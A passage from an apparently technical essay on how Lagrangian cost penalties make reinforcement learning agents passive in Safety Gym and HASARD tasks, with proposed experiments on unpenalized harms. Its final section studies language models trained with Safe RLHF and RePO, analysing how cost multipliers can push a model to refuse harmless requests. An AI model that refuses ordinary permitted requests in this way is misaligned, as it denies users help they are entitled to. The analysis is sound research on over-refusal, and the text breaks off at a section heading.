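Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether PID agents do better on level 3 if they start on easier levels. Some agents trained on level 3 for 300 million steps, and others for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn. The table gives the results for Remedy Rush, along with those from the longer runs in the main experiments.

| Training | Total steps | Return | Cost | Return per harmful item |
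|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only | 300 million | 6.65 | 3.89 | 1.7 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn | 300 million | 18.82 | 4.90 | 3.8 |
| Level 3 only | 500 million | 13.51 | 5.14 | 2.6 |

The agents that trained only on level 3 for 300 million steps earned a low return because they had to learn the task and the avoidance together. The cost limit can't explain the low return, since the agents that had started on easier levels earned nearly three times as much within the same limit of 5, despite spending only a third as long on level 3. The task reward isn't especially hard to learn on level 3 either, since unconstrained PPO earned 53.16 there without any easier levels.

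The directly trained agents left about a fifth of their allowance unused, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap. If they had used all of it at the same rate, their return would have been about 8.5. Most of the gap comes from differences in how much reward the agents collected per harmful item picked up. The directly trained agents had learned some selective avoidance and were not just idling part of the time. At a cost of 3.89, the mixture line gives a return of only about 3.0, less than half of what they earned. But they had not learned to avoid harmful items well enough to be very active within the allowance.

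The two-variable model suggests why skill from an easier level would help. The threshold p* applies to an agent that starts with no skill. If the agent starts with activity p₀ and skill q₀, it recovers when:

p₀ + q₀ > p*

An agent that is better at avoiding hazards can therefore recover from passivity while moving less. At λ = 1, p* is 0.65, so an unskilled agent has to be moving at least 65% of the time to recover. An agent that already avoids half the hazards needs to be moving only 15% of the time. That skill is easier to learn in Level 1.

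This experiment resembles the restart test for traps. In effect, the agents arrived at level 3 with a better policy than the directly trained agents had, and their return was still higher after 100 million more steps on that level. The trap was not permanent, though, because direct training doubled its return to 13.51 with 500 million steps. At least some of the gap at 300 million steps therefore came from slow learning. We don't know what returns the two methods would reach with much longer training, and the comparison includes no measure of the spread between runs.

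Easier levels can help for reasons other than reducing passivity, as in Collateral Damage. The agent in that task can't move, yet training on all three levels raised its return from 11.46 to 15.32 at almost the same cost (5.29 against 5.22). It was already using its full cost allowance, so it had probably learned to aim better. Tomilin and colleagues write that the easier levels prevent overly cautious behavior, but for this comparison they report only return and cost. Heatmaps from both groups in Remedy Rush would show whether the directly trained agents covered less ground.

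Even the better-trained agents earned only about half as much reward as the human player on level 3. Tomilin and colleagues note that none of their baselines learned to look for the night-vision goggles early in the episode. Picking up the goggles gives no reward, so an agent learns that they are useful only if it keeps collecting items in the dark, which a penalty on harmful items discourages.

### Why Doggo didn't walk

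The most complete failure in the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark came with the four-legged Doggo robot. Ray and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the simpler robots. Even so, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of unconstrained PPO's return, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5.4% of it. Both held cost close to the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, earned 55.2% of the return but exceeded the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO did.

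Ray and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn safe locomotion, which isn't quite the same as passivity, because a robot that never learned to walk differs from one that can walk but stays put. Both fit the definition of blanket passivity because they are less active than the unconstrained robot everywhere on the floor, provided that the one that can't walk isn't thrashing about. But they need different remedies. The designer could tell them apart by removing the penalty and continuing to train. A robot that can already walk should recover most of its return within a few cycles, while one that can't may need tens of millions of steps.

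The penalty probably did more harm to Doggo because walking takes a long time to learn. Ray and colleagues designed the robot so that random actions keep it upright and move it around a little. An untrained Doggo can wander into hazards long before it can walk toward a goal. Its return per contact is close to zero at this stage, so in the two-variable model even a tiny multiplier makes stopping worthwhile. The Point robot gets past this stage much sooner.

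Later work suggests that safe walking was possible within the cost limit on DoggoGoal1, although the 2019 agents failed to learn it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduces LAMBDA, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to improve the policy. LAMBDA reportedly solved DoggoGoal1 within 2 million steps, a fiftieth of the training that the 2019 agents received. Stooke and colleagues' proportional control had also kept the return relatively high on DoggoGoal2, without a learned model. The evidence is weaker for the Button and Push tasks.

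In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) studied a different Doggo task that helps separate the effect of the penalty from the difficulty of walking. The robot has to reach a single goal on a floor with eight hazards, and a collision ends the episode. It loses one point for every step and 100 for a collision, and a separate cost counts the steps it spends within 30 centimeters of an obstacle. During training, their method, SPEIS, adds a second policy that proposes a subgoal roughly halfway to the goal by the agent's own estimate of distance. Training then pulls the main policy toward the actions it would take if heading for the subgoal.

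The table shows how episodes ended for the Doggo and Point robots. The last column is the remainder after successes and collisions, presumably episodes in which the robot ran out of time.

| Robot | Method | Cost penalty | Reached goal | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo | SAC | no | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| Doggo | SAC-Lagrangian | yes | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Doggo | Subgoals | no | 74.1% | 20% | 6% |
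| Doggo | Subgoals (SPEIS) | yes | 79.2% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Point | SAC | no | 61.3% | 12.3% | 26% |
| Point | SAC-Lagrangian | yes | 53.6% | 3.5% | 43% |
| Point | Subgoals | no | 88.6% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Point | Subgoals (SPEIS) | yes | 92.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Angulo and colleagues write that the SAC-Lagrangian agent "prefers to stay in place". The Point results fit that description fairly well. Adding the cost penalty to SAC reduced the collision rate by 9 percentage points and the success rate by 8, so the share of episodes that ended in neither rose from 26% to 43%. For Doggo, the cost penalty can't be the main cause of such episodes, because 77% of SAC's episodes already ended in neither without it.

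That baseline still has a penalty, though, because its reward includes the 100-point loss for a collision. The same problem affects another of Angulo and colleagues' tests, in which a simulated car drives through narrow corridors. On the harder set of routes, neither SAC nor SAC-Lagrangian had any successes or collisions. The cost multiplier evidently made no difference there, but the collision penalty may have.

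Once Doggo had subgoals to guide its exploration, adding the cost penalty no longer reduced its success rate. Collisions fell from 20% to 5.8%, and unfinished episodes made up most of the difference. This fits Angulo and colleagues' description of a robot that heads for the goal but stops at a safe distance when the way ahead looks dangerous. At least on this task, a robot that explores well can learn to walk under a cost penalty without becoming passive.

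### Bringing in the penalty gradually

If agents get trapped because the penalty is applied before they have any skill, the designer could introduce it later or more gently. The simplest option is a *warm start*, where the agent first learns the task without any penalty. PPO-Lagrangian already does a little of this when its multiplier starts at zero.

The two-variable model suggests that a warm start makes the agent active but doesn't teach it to avoid hazards. With λ at zero, the derivative for avoidance is −paR, so training discourages detours. When the penalty begins, the agent has p₀ = 1 and q₀ = 0.

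Whether that is enough depends on how fast the agent learns to avoid hazards. At λ = 1, an agent that starts fully active but unskilled stops acting if it learns avoidance a quarter as fast as it changes its activity. If the agent starts with some skill, the condition for recovery at that speed is p₀ + 2q₀ > 2p*, so a fully active agent recovers if it already avoids a little over 15% of the hazards. A little practice at avoidance can therefore help more than a long warm start.

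A *scheduled cost limit* could provide that practice. It starts near the cost of the unconstrained agent and falls to d. If it falls slowly enough, λ can stay in the model's useful range of 0.08 to 0.4 while the agent's skill improves. The ADRC method's moving target works similarly, although its effect on return was mixed. For their zero-limit tasks, Tomilin and colleagues propose shrinking the limit step by step to zero, but they leave this for future work.

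*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) adjusts the cost limit according to the agent's progress instead of a fixed schedule. It leaves the limits unchanged during an early phase to encourage exploration, then alternates between two stages. In one, the agent maximizes return under a cost limit. In the other, it minimizes cost while keeping its return above a floor set to its recent average return. Each stage's results help set the limit for the next.

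The floor on return rules out idling, because an agent that stops moving falls below it. A cost limit alone can't do this. But the floor could also block useful detours. In the two-variable model, an agent that moves all the time and avoids no hazards earns a return of 20. With a floor of 20, the agent couldn't avoid any hazards, because every detour reduces its return. A slightly lower floor of 16 would let it avoid every hazard, but only if it moved all the time.

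Comparisons of these schedules have to use the same final limit and total number of steps. Otherwise, an agent whose limit is still falling when training ends will look more active simply because it is allowed more contacts. Recording the multiplier λ throughout training would also show whether a successful schedule kept λ low while the agent was learning to steer, or only made the agent stop moving later.

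## Whether passive agents are cautious about unpenalized harms

A designer who can't get rid of passivity might accept it, because a robot that rarely moves breaks few things, including things she forgot to put in the cost signal. But *general caution* means a lower rate of harm per unit of activity, including harm from unlisted hazards, so we have to look at how much harm the robot does when it moves.

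### Harm per meter

Harm per episode is the distance a robot drives multiplied by the harm it does per meter. Passivity lowers the distance, and caution lowers the harm per meter.

Suppose a robot trained without a penalty drives 50 meters per episode and hits an unlisted vase 10 times. A robot trained with the penalty drives 10 meters, a cut of 80%. Its vase contacts could come out in several ways:

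| Vase contacts per episode | Contacts per meter | Compared with the unconstrained robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | the same rate, with less exposure |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | a quarter of the rate, which suggests caution |
| 4 | 0.40 | twice the rate |

With 4 contacts, the robot hits the vase 60% less often per episode but does twice as much harm for every meter it drives.

Less exposure is a benefit if nobody needs the robot's work, but contacts per goal matter more if somebody does. Suppose the unconstrained robot reaches 10 goals per episode with its 10 contacts, and the passive one reaches 1 goal with 2 contacts. To reach 100 goals, the unconstrained robot would make 100 contacts over 10 episodes, while the passive one would make 200 over 100 episodes.

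A rate per meter can also make a robot look more cautious than it is if it circles in an empty corner. To correct for this, a researcher can count how often the robot comes within half a meter of the vase and calculate what share of those approaches end in contact. She should also count separate contacts rather than time steps in contact, because a slow robot takes longer to brush past the vase.

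The severity of contact also matters. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* defines separate costs for touching a vase and for displacing it. A uniformly slow robot may touch the vase as often per meter as a faster one but hit it less hard. If only hard knocks break vases, slowness reduces breakages per meter even though the robot isn't reacting to the vase.

### The argument that a multiplier can't teach caution

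There is a simple argument that raising λ can't make an agent careful about things outside the cost signal:

1. Training favors one policy over another only if it scores higher on return minus λ times cost.
2. The cost signal doesn't count contacts with the unlisted hazard.
3. Those contacts don't change the return either.
4. So if two policies have the same return and the same listed cost, they score the same at every λ, even if one breaks ten vases and the other breaks none.
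5. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the careful policy, however large λ becomes.

Any fall in unlisted harm would then be a by-product of something else, such as driving less.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the object. Hitting a wall stops a robot and reduces its reward, so even an unconstrained agent learns to avoid walls. An agent might also avoid an unpenalized hazard because it tends to be near a penalized one.

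The bigger gap comes after the fifth step. Policies that score the same aren't equally likely to result from training, because neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. An agent that has learned to steer around one kind of obstacle may also steer around another that looks like it, even if hitting the second carries no penalty. How far this caution extends should depend on how similar the two hazards are in the agent's observations.

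The same tendency could make an agent passive instead, if it generalizes "slow down" rather than "steer around". So generalization alone doesn't determine whether a penalized agent becomes careful.

### A vase and a pillar that cost nothing

Researchers could test this with two unpenalized objects in Safety Gym: the vase in the level 1 Goal task and the pillar in the level 1 Push task. Harder levels of both tasks penalize the same kinds of object, so Ray and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, clearly regarded them as things to avoid.

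The robot can detect the vase. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* lists three simulated distance sensors, or lidars, for the level 1 task, one each for the goal, hazards and vases. Each gives 16 readings, covering different directions around the robot. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, each lidar registers only its own kind of object.

It is therefore not obvious how learning to avoid hazards would teach the robot to avoid the vase. In an ordinary network, the hazard readings and the vase readings enter through separate weights. Contacts with hazards train the hazard weights to turn the robot away. The vase weights start random, and nothing links a vase on the left to a hazard on the left. If the vase weights affect steering, they are about as likely to turn the robot toward the vase as away from it. Slowing down, however, affects contact with every object.

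Avoiding hazards could raise the rate of vase contacts. By default, Safety Gym's environment code, *engine.py*, places the center of a vase at least 55 centimeters from the center of any hazard. A hazard has a radius of 30 centimeters, so vases always stand on hazard-free floor. Eight hazards of that size cover about 2.3 of the 9 square meters in the level 1 Goal task. A robot that never enters a hazard drives only on the remaining three quarters of the floor, where the vase is, so it could have up to a third more vase contacts per meter driven than a robot that drives everywhere. This is a rough geometric estimate, and smaller hazards would shrink the effect.

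The pillar is a less useful test because it violates the third premise. It is a rigid barrier, so a robot that drives into it, or pushes its box into it, gets stuck and loses reward. A penalized robot might therefore avoid the pillar for the same reason an unconstrained one does. The vase barely obstructs the robot because it is a 20-centimeter cube with a density setting of 0.001, which gives it a mass of eight milligrams if the units are kilograms and meters.

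But the vase is a hard test of the generalization argument. It is present throughout training, and going around it loses a little reward and avoids no penalty. If the agent initially treated the vase like a hazard, training would gradually remove that caution. An agent that hit the vase as often as ever could therefore still be careful around objects it had never encountered.

Agents that see images would be more likely to generalize, because the same visual features respond to many kinds of object. In Remedy Rush, for example, a researcher could replace some of the harmful items with unfamiliar ones after training and count how often the agent picks them up per item it passes. The cost in another HASARD task, Detonator's Dilemma, already combines harm to neutral creatures with harm to the agent itself, and Tomilin and colleagues suggest splitting them into separate constraints. Penalizing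 only one of these harms would be a weaker test, since the same explosion can cause both, and avoiding it reduces both without any generalization.

### Moving trained agents to new hazards and tasks

Nobody appears to have published contact counts for the unpenalized vase or pillar. The nearest evidence comes from work that transfers something an agent has learned to a new setting.

Ray and colleagues proposed two such experiments. The first changes the safety requirements but keeps the task the same, to measure how quickly the agent adapts. The second changes the task but keeps the requirements the same, to test whether the agent forgets how to be safe while it learns the new task. They suggested using the existing levels 1 and 2 of each task for the first experiment.

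For the Goal task, researchers could use this pair to measure general caution directly by testing the agent before any retraining. Hitting a vase incurs a cost in level 2, but an agent from level 1 has never been penalized for it, so its contacts in its first level 2 episodes would show how it treats vases by default. The comparison has to allow for the layout. Level 2 has 10 vases on 16 square meters, against 1 on 9 in level 1, so a robot that ignores vases should hit nearly six times as many per meter. Hazards become less dense, falling from 0.89 to 0.63 per square meter.

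Several papers show that safety can carry over to a new task when the hazards are similar. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a *safety critic* on one set of tasks, then used it to restrict the agent's behavior while the agent learned modified versions of those tasks. They tested it on simulated navigation, a four-legged walker and a robot hand that turns objects. Agents with the critic learned faster and had substantially fewer accidents, such as falling or dropping an object, than agents trained with standard methods. But the critic is a separate component built for transfer, and a plain Lagrangian agent has no equivalent.

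*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) measures side effects directly in SafeLife, a suite of grid-world tasks. It trains a separate safety agent to influence the main agent's behavior. A safety agent trained on one task worked on others without retraining, and its results generally matched those of SARL trained from scratch. In one environment, however, agents with an ordinary reward penalty did about as well as those with the transferred safety agent. SARL trains the safety agent on side effects, so the transfer results cover penalized harms in new tasks, not unpenalized harms.

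Other methods transfer different things:

- *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a guide that observes costs but no task reward, then uses it to keep a new agent safe while it learns the real task.
- *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) reuses constrained policies on tasks with different objectives, and it did better than transfer that took no account of safety.
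- *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) adds a module that suppresses risky exploration near hazards, because an agent might otherwise forget to avoid them when it retrains. It assumes that the unsafe states are the same in every task.

The fact that researchers built these methods suggests that constrained agents do not reliably stay safe on new tasks by themselves, but it is weak evidence about how often agents fail without them.

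There is less evidence about new hazards. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) looked for an extra cost function that would help Safety Gym agents avoid contacts altogether. They generated 50 random candidates, trained agents with each, kept the 10% of candidates that led to the fewest contacts and made altered copies of those for the next round. The search used only the Point robot in a Goal task with hazards, but the resulting function also helped agents reach zero contacts with pillars, in Push tasks and with other robots. However, the researchers trained new agents in each setting and penalized them for hitting the pillars, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent trained on hazards does when it first meets a pillar.

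In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), a program inferred safety rules from an expert's behavior in the Goal and Push tasks. Agents trained with rules from their own task nearly matched the expert's reward and cost, but agents trained with rules from the other task performed noticeably worse. So even explicit rules about the same sort of hazard can fit a new task poorly, and a policy without separate rules seems unlikely to do better.

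*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested trained agents more directly. It used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, to manage simulated diabetes patients of three types and three age groups. Policies that had met their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on patients they hadn't trained on. Adding a filter that blocks actions predicted to be unsafe raised the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13–14% for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

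This result is the best available evidence against general caution, because a cautious agent should have kept some safety margin for unfamiliar patients. The evidence is still indirect, since new patients are not the same as an unpenalized hazard, and the result doesn't show whether any of these agents were passive.

### An experiment with the free vase

The missing vase measurement would be easy to make. A researcher could train agents on the level 1 Goal task in the usual way and save them. *engine.py* has one setting that controls whether the robot senses vases and another that controls whether they count toward the cost. If she turns on the cost setting after training, the simulator should report vase contacts without changing what the robot senses or how it behaves. The reinforcement learning library ALF lists separate entries for vase contact, displacement and velocity in Safety Gym's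 output.

The experiment needs five kinds of agent:

- unconstrained PPO
- PPO-Lagrangian at cost limits of 25 and 10, since the tighter limit gave a much lower return on PointGoal1
- unconstrained PPO with all its actions scaled down at test time, until it drives as far as the PPO-Lagrangian agent
- PPO-Lagrangian with the vase included in the cost, to show how low the contact rate can go
- an untrained network, to show how often a robot hits the vase by accident

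The scaled-down agent is the most important comparison because it moves less but has learned nothing from the penalty. If a passive agent is no less likely to break the vase than the scaled-down agent, its training hasn't made it careful.

For each agent, the researcher should record the distance driven, approaches to the vase, and contacts and their speeds. Because the vase is light, a robot could knock it out of the way or push it for several meters, which would distort the contact count. It is safer to count only the first contact in each episode and divide the total by the distance driven before those contacts, including the full distance in episodes without any.

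The explanations predict different results:

| What the penalty taught the robot | Vase contacts per meter, relative to unconstrained PPO | Share of approaches that end in contact | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop for part of the episode | about 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| To drive slowly everywhere | about 1 | unchanged | lower |
| To steer around listed hazards only | 1 to 1.3 | unchanged | unchanged |
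| To be careful around objects in general | well below 1 | lower | probably lower |

A thousand test episodes per agent should be enough to distinguish these. If the robot is about as wide as the vase, it hits the vase whenever its center passes within 20 centimeters of the vase's center. A robot driving at random on 9 square meters would then hit the vase about once every 22 meters. A passive robot that covers 4 meters per episode would make about 160 first contacts in a thousand episodes, with a random error of about 8% on its rate. Differences between training runs are probably larger, so the researcher would want ten or more seeds. An agent that never moves would make no contacts, and its rate per meter would be undefined rather than zero.

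The result would apply to agents with separate sensors for each kind of object. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with agents that see images and with an object absent during training to test generalization properly.

### Harm from standing still

Harm per meter assumes that moving causes the harm. If moving obstacles can hit a stationary robot, some of the harm depends on time instead:

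harm per episode = (harm per step at rest × steps) + (harm per meter × meters)

Suppose obstacles hit the robot 3 times per episode whatever it does, on top of the 0.2 contacts per meter in the earlier example. The unconstrained robot then has 13 contacts in 50 meters, and the passive one has 5 in 10 meters. That is 0.26 and 0.5 contacts per meter, so the passive robot looks almost twice as careless, although both drive equally carefully. A test with the motors off would measure the 3 background contacts, and subtracting them gives 0.2 contacts per meter for both.

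In Safety Gym's Button tasks, this background may be zero for a robot that never leaves its starting point. By default, *engine.py* places the robot at least 90 centimeters from the center of each moving obstacle's circular path, which has a radius of 30 centimeters. The obstacle therefore stays at least 60 centimeters away, and the robot incurs a cost only within 20 centimeters or on contact. Individual tasks can change these defaults, but the defaults support the earlier assumption that an idle robot on PointButton1 has a cost near zero. A robot that drives off and then stops on an obstacle's path incurs much more cost, because the obstacle returns repeatedly.

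Inaction can cause harm. A diabetes controller that gives no insulin can't cause an overdose, but a patient who depends on insulin will become seriously ill. Dividing harm by the amount of insulin given would make no sense here. Time in the target range, which Kwon and colleagues report, is a better measure because it falls when the controller gives too little insulin or too much.

A Lagrangian penalty can discourage harm from inaction if the designer includes that harm in the cost function. An idle policy then incurs a cost and may exceed the limit. If the designer leaves the harm out, the penalty can make it worse, because the agent lowers its measured cost by doing less. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway to avoid bumping into people could block a fire exit and still incur zero cost.

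### When the agent becomes active again

The difference between caution and low exposure matters most when a passive agent becomes active again. In the earlier example, two passive robots each drive 10 meters per episode, one with 0.2 vase contacts per meter and the other with 0.05. If both go back to driving 50 meters per episode and their contact rates don't change, the first has 10 contacts per episode, as many as the unconstrained robot, and the second has 2.5.

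A designer can increase unpenalized harms without changing the safety settings. Suppose she doubles the task reward because the robot is too slow, and continues training. In the two-variable model, this doubles the multiplier λ at which the agent begins to benefit from moving less, so an agent that had stopped may start again. If its listed cost then exceeds the limit, λ rises and penalizes that cost more heavily. Vase contacts aren't part of the listed cost, so they don't raise λ, and they can increase with distance while the safety figures she monitors stay within the limit.

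Lifting the penalty and retraining the agent could test whether it was cautious, but retraining may remove any caution it had, since detours reduce reward. A high contact rate after a million more steps would therefore be weak evidence about the original agent. It would be better to measure contacts per meter as soon as the agent is active again, and track how they change from there.

She can also test a passive agent without retraining it. *engine.py* lets a user fix the positions of the robot and the vase and the robot's starting angle. A short script could drive the robot forward for a second and then hand control to the trained policy. The vase would be in the robot's path in half the trials and elsewhere in the rest, leaving the floor ahead empty. A merely passive robot should brake equally hard in both cases, while one that is careful about vases should brake harder, or turn, when a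 vase is in front of it.

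## Refusal in language models trained with a cost multiplier

Refusing to answer is a language model's equivalent of standing still. If a designer penalizes harmful answers during fine-tuning, the model can reduce the penalty by refusing harmful requests, which is selective avoidance. It can also refuse requests in general, including harmless ones about recipes or grammar, which is blanket passivity.

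### Safe RLHF

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from safety. Annotators ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each response as safe or harmful. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

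Rankings only determine the difference between two responses' scores, so the safety labels set the zero point. Harmful responses should get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. A language model can therefore keep lowering its cost below zero by giving safer responses, while the cost for a robot in Safety Gym can't go below zero.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every response. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. They also changed the usual multiplier update to:

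λ ← λ · exp(αλ(average cost − limit))

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches. A high multiplier falls quickly under this rule. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 4 points below the limit, λ drops from 5 to 1 in about 20 updates, whereas the standard rule would need 100. But λ never reaches zero, and needs another 225 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1. The rule should therefore shorten a large overshoot but leave a small penalty in place for a long time.

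Training started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model's answers more helpful, and its Elo score for helpfulness (a rating based on pairwise comparisons) rose by 364 points. A model that refused everything would be unlikely to gain that much. However, many of the evaluation prompts targeted specific categories of harm or came from deliberate attacks on the model, so the results don't show how often it refused ordinary requests.

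### Fixed and adaptive weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the helpfulness and harmlessness of each model's answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the adaptive multiplier gave the best balance.

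The poor helpfulness at high weights could be due to refusals, much as a fixed penalty of 2 eliminated the return in Remedy Rush. It could also be due to vague or evasive answers, which a win rate doesn't distinguish from refusals.

The cost multiplier λ started at 1 in the first round. Dai and colleagues plot λ alongside the moving average of cost and report that λ was smaller once the model met the cost limit. They say this kept the model from optimizing too heavily for harmlessness. Plotting refusals over the same period would test that explanation.

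The three rounds can roughly substitute for checkpoints. Responses shifted toward lower cost in the first round, and harmful content declined further in the second. In the third, responses moved toward higher reward while most stayed harmless. This resembles the behavior of the HASARD agent that restricted its movements and later ventured out again. But each round also had a new mix of prompts and newly trained reward and cost models, so the recovery in reward may have had little to do with λ.

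### Meeting an average limit by refusing harmless requests

In an example with made-up numbers, a model receives 80 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, and the limit on average cost is 0. The cost is −2 for answering a harmless request, 10 for answering a harmful one, and −6 for any refusal.

| Policy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
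| Refuse 10 harmless requests | 10 | 20 | 0.00 |
| Refuse 3 harmful requests | 0 | 17 | −0.08 |
| Refuse all harmful requests | 0 | 0 | −2.80 |

The second policy meets the limit without preventing any harmful answers, but the limit doesn't favor this policy. Refusing a harmful request lowers the total cost by 16, compared with 4 for a harmless one. If both refusals reduce reward by the same amount, a well-trained model refuses harmful requests first. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds would have to refuse 6.25% of all requests, including five harmless requests and only one or two harmful ones.

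A multiplier that is too high can make a model refuse harmless requests even if it can tell them from harmful ones. If answering either kind earns 2 more points of reward than refusing, then refusing scores higher than answering above λ = 2/16 = 0.125 for harmful requests and above λ = 2/4 = 0.5 for harmless ones. Between those values the penalty produces selective avoidance, as it did between 0.08 and 0.4 in the two-variable robot model.

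However, the language model has an additional incentive to be passive. An accurate penalty doesn't discourage a robot from moving in open space, but in this example even an accurate cost model favors refusing a harmless request, because it assigns a lower cost to refusing (−6) than to answering (−2).

A cost multiplier favors refusals over ordinary safe answers only if refusals get a lower cost, which depends partly on the annotators. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of Safe RLHF for models that also take images, has annotators give a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0 and reserve scores of 2 and 3 for careful explanations. A cost model that learned this distinction would give little credit for simply declining.

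### A limit on every response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term *safety compensation* for the problem that a model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving unsafe responses. In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

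The paper's method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two costs become 0 and 5, so the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. In each batch, RePO trains the model to maximize reward alone on safe responses, and reward minus λ times cost on unsafe ones. In the example with 100 requests, refusing a harmless request would no longer earn any credit, and the model would lose the 2 points of reward.

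The multiplier λ in RePO grows with the average of max(C, 0), up to a cap, and never falls. This resembles the zero-limit HASARD tasks, where agents with a multiplier that couldn't fall often learned to do nothing. RePO is less likely to cause such passivity because even a very large λ has no direct effect on responses that the cost model scores as safe. It could still affect them indirectly, since the same network weights produce answers to harmful and harmless prompts.

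Peng and colleagues applied RePO to Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. For Alpaca, they compared RePO with the model Dai and colleagues had released, and for Llama, they trained the Safe RLHF version themselves.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | n/a | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
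| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | n/a | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF models lost reward even though their average cost was far below zero. For robots, a low return with an unused cost allowance was a sign of a learning trap. RePO also found policies with both higher reward and lower cost, so the cost limit can't explain the lost reward.

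But this doesn't prove blanket refusal. More than half of Alpaca's original responses to these prompts were unsafe, so many of the prompts probably called for a refusal, and even justified refusals may lower the reward. Peng and colleagues regard the comparison as a test of replacing C with max(C, 0), but RePO also has a multiplier that can't fall and used a different learning rate.

The training logs give clearer evidence that responses can be unsafe even when the average is good. In one comparison, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO. Peng and colleagues also argue that an average limit can make some responses overly restrictive, but none of these measurements includes refusals of harmless requests.

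### Other ways to change the constraint

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that enforcing a limit on every response makes training brittle, because training then depends on the worst violation. Its own method returns to a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so it stops rewarding extra refusals once the average is low enough. But the penalty would also not apply to the unsafe response in Peng and colleagues' example, because the average of −10 and 5 is below zero.

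*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) keeps a separate limit and multiplier for each training example. The method can loosen an example's limit, but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the change. A single example whose limit can't be met therefore doesn't have to dominate training.

Hounie and colleagues' safety task also treats refusing harmless requests as a harm. The model must refuse unsafe prompts with at least a certain probability and safe ones with at most a certain probability. Within those limits, it stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model. Hounie and colleagues compare a fixed penalty, an average limit and individual limits, and report that their approach reduces the worst violations while largely preserving performance across three tasks.

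This comes closest to addressing how the form of the constraint affects refusals. It doesn't show whether a penalty on harmful answers alone causes blanket refusal, though, because the training objective directly discourages blanket refusal. The method is also supervised, so the model learns from prepared responses instead of trying out its own. A model that refuses too much is still trained on good answers to harmless prompts, so it can't get stuck refusing because it has stopped exploring.

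Other methods apply the cost constraint differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, which might encourage more refusals if the model needs a safety margin. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. Both methods differ from Safe RLHF in more than the multiplier, so comparing either with Safe RLHF would not isolate the multiplier's effect.

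No study appears to have isolated the multiplier's effect on refusals of harmless requests or tracked that effect across checkpoints. A researcher could do both by fine-tuning copies of one model with the same reward and cost models, using a different fixed λ for each of several runs and an adaptive λ for another. The researcher would then test checkpoints from throughout each run on harmful requests, plainly harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

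The prompts that sound dangerous correspond to the floor near a hazard, and the plainly harmless ones to open space. If refusals rise only for prompts that sound dangerous, the model is overcautious near hazards but not passive everywhere. If refusals of plainly harmless prompts rise and fall with λ, overshoot is a likely cause. Repeating the runs with negative costs set to zero would show how much of the effect comes from the extra credit for refusing.

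### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

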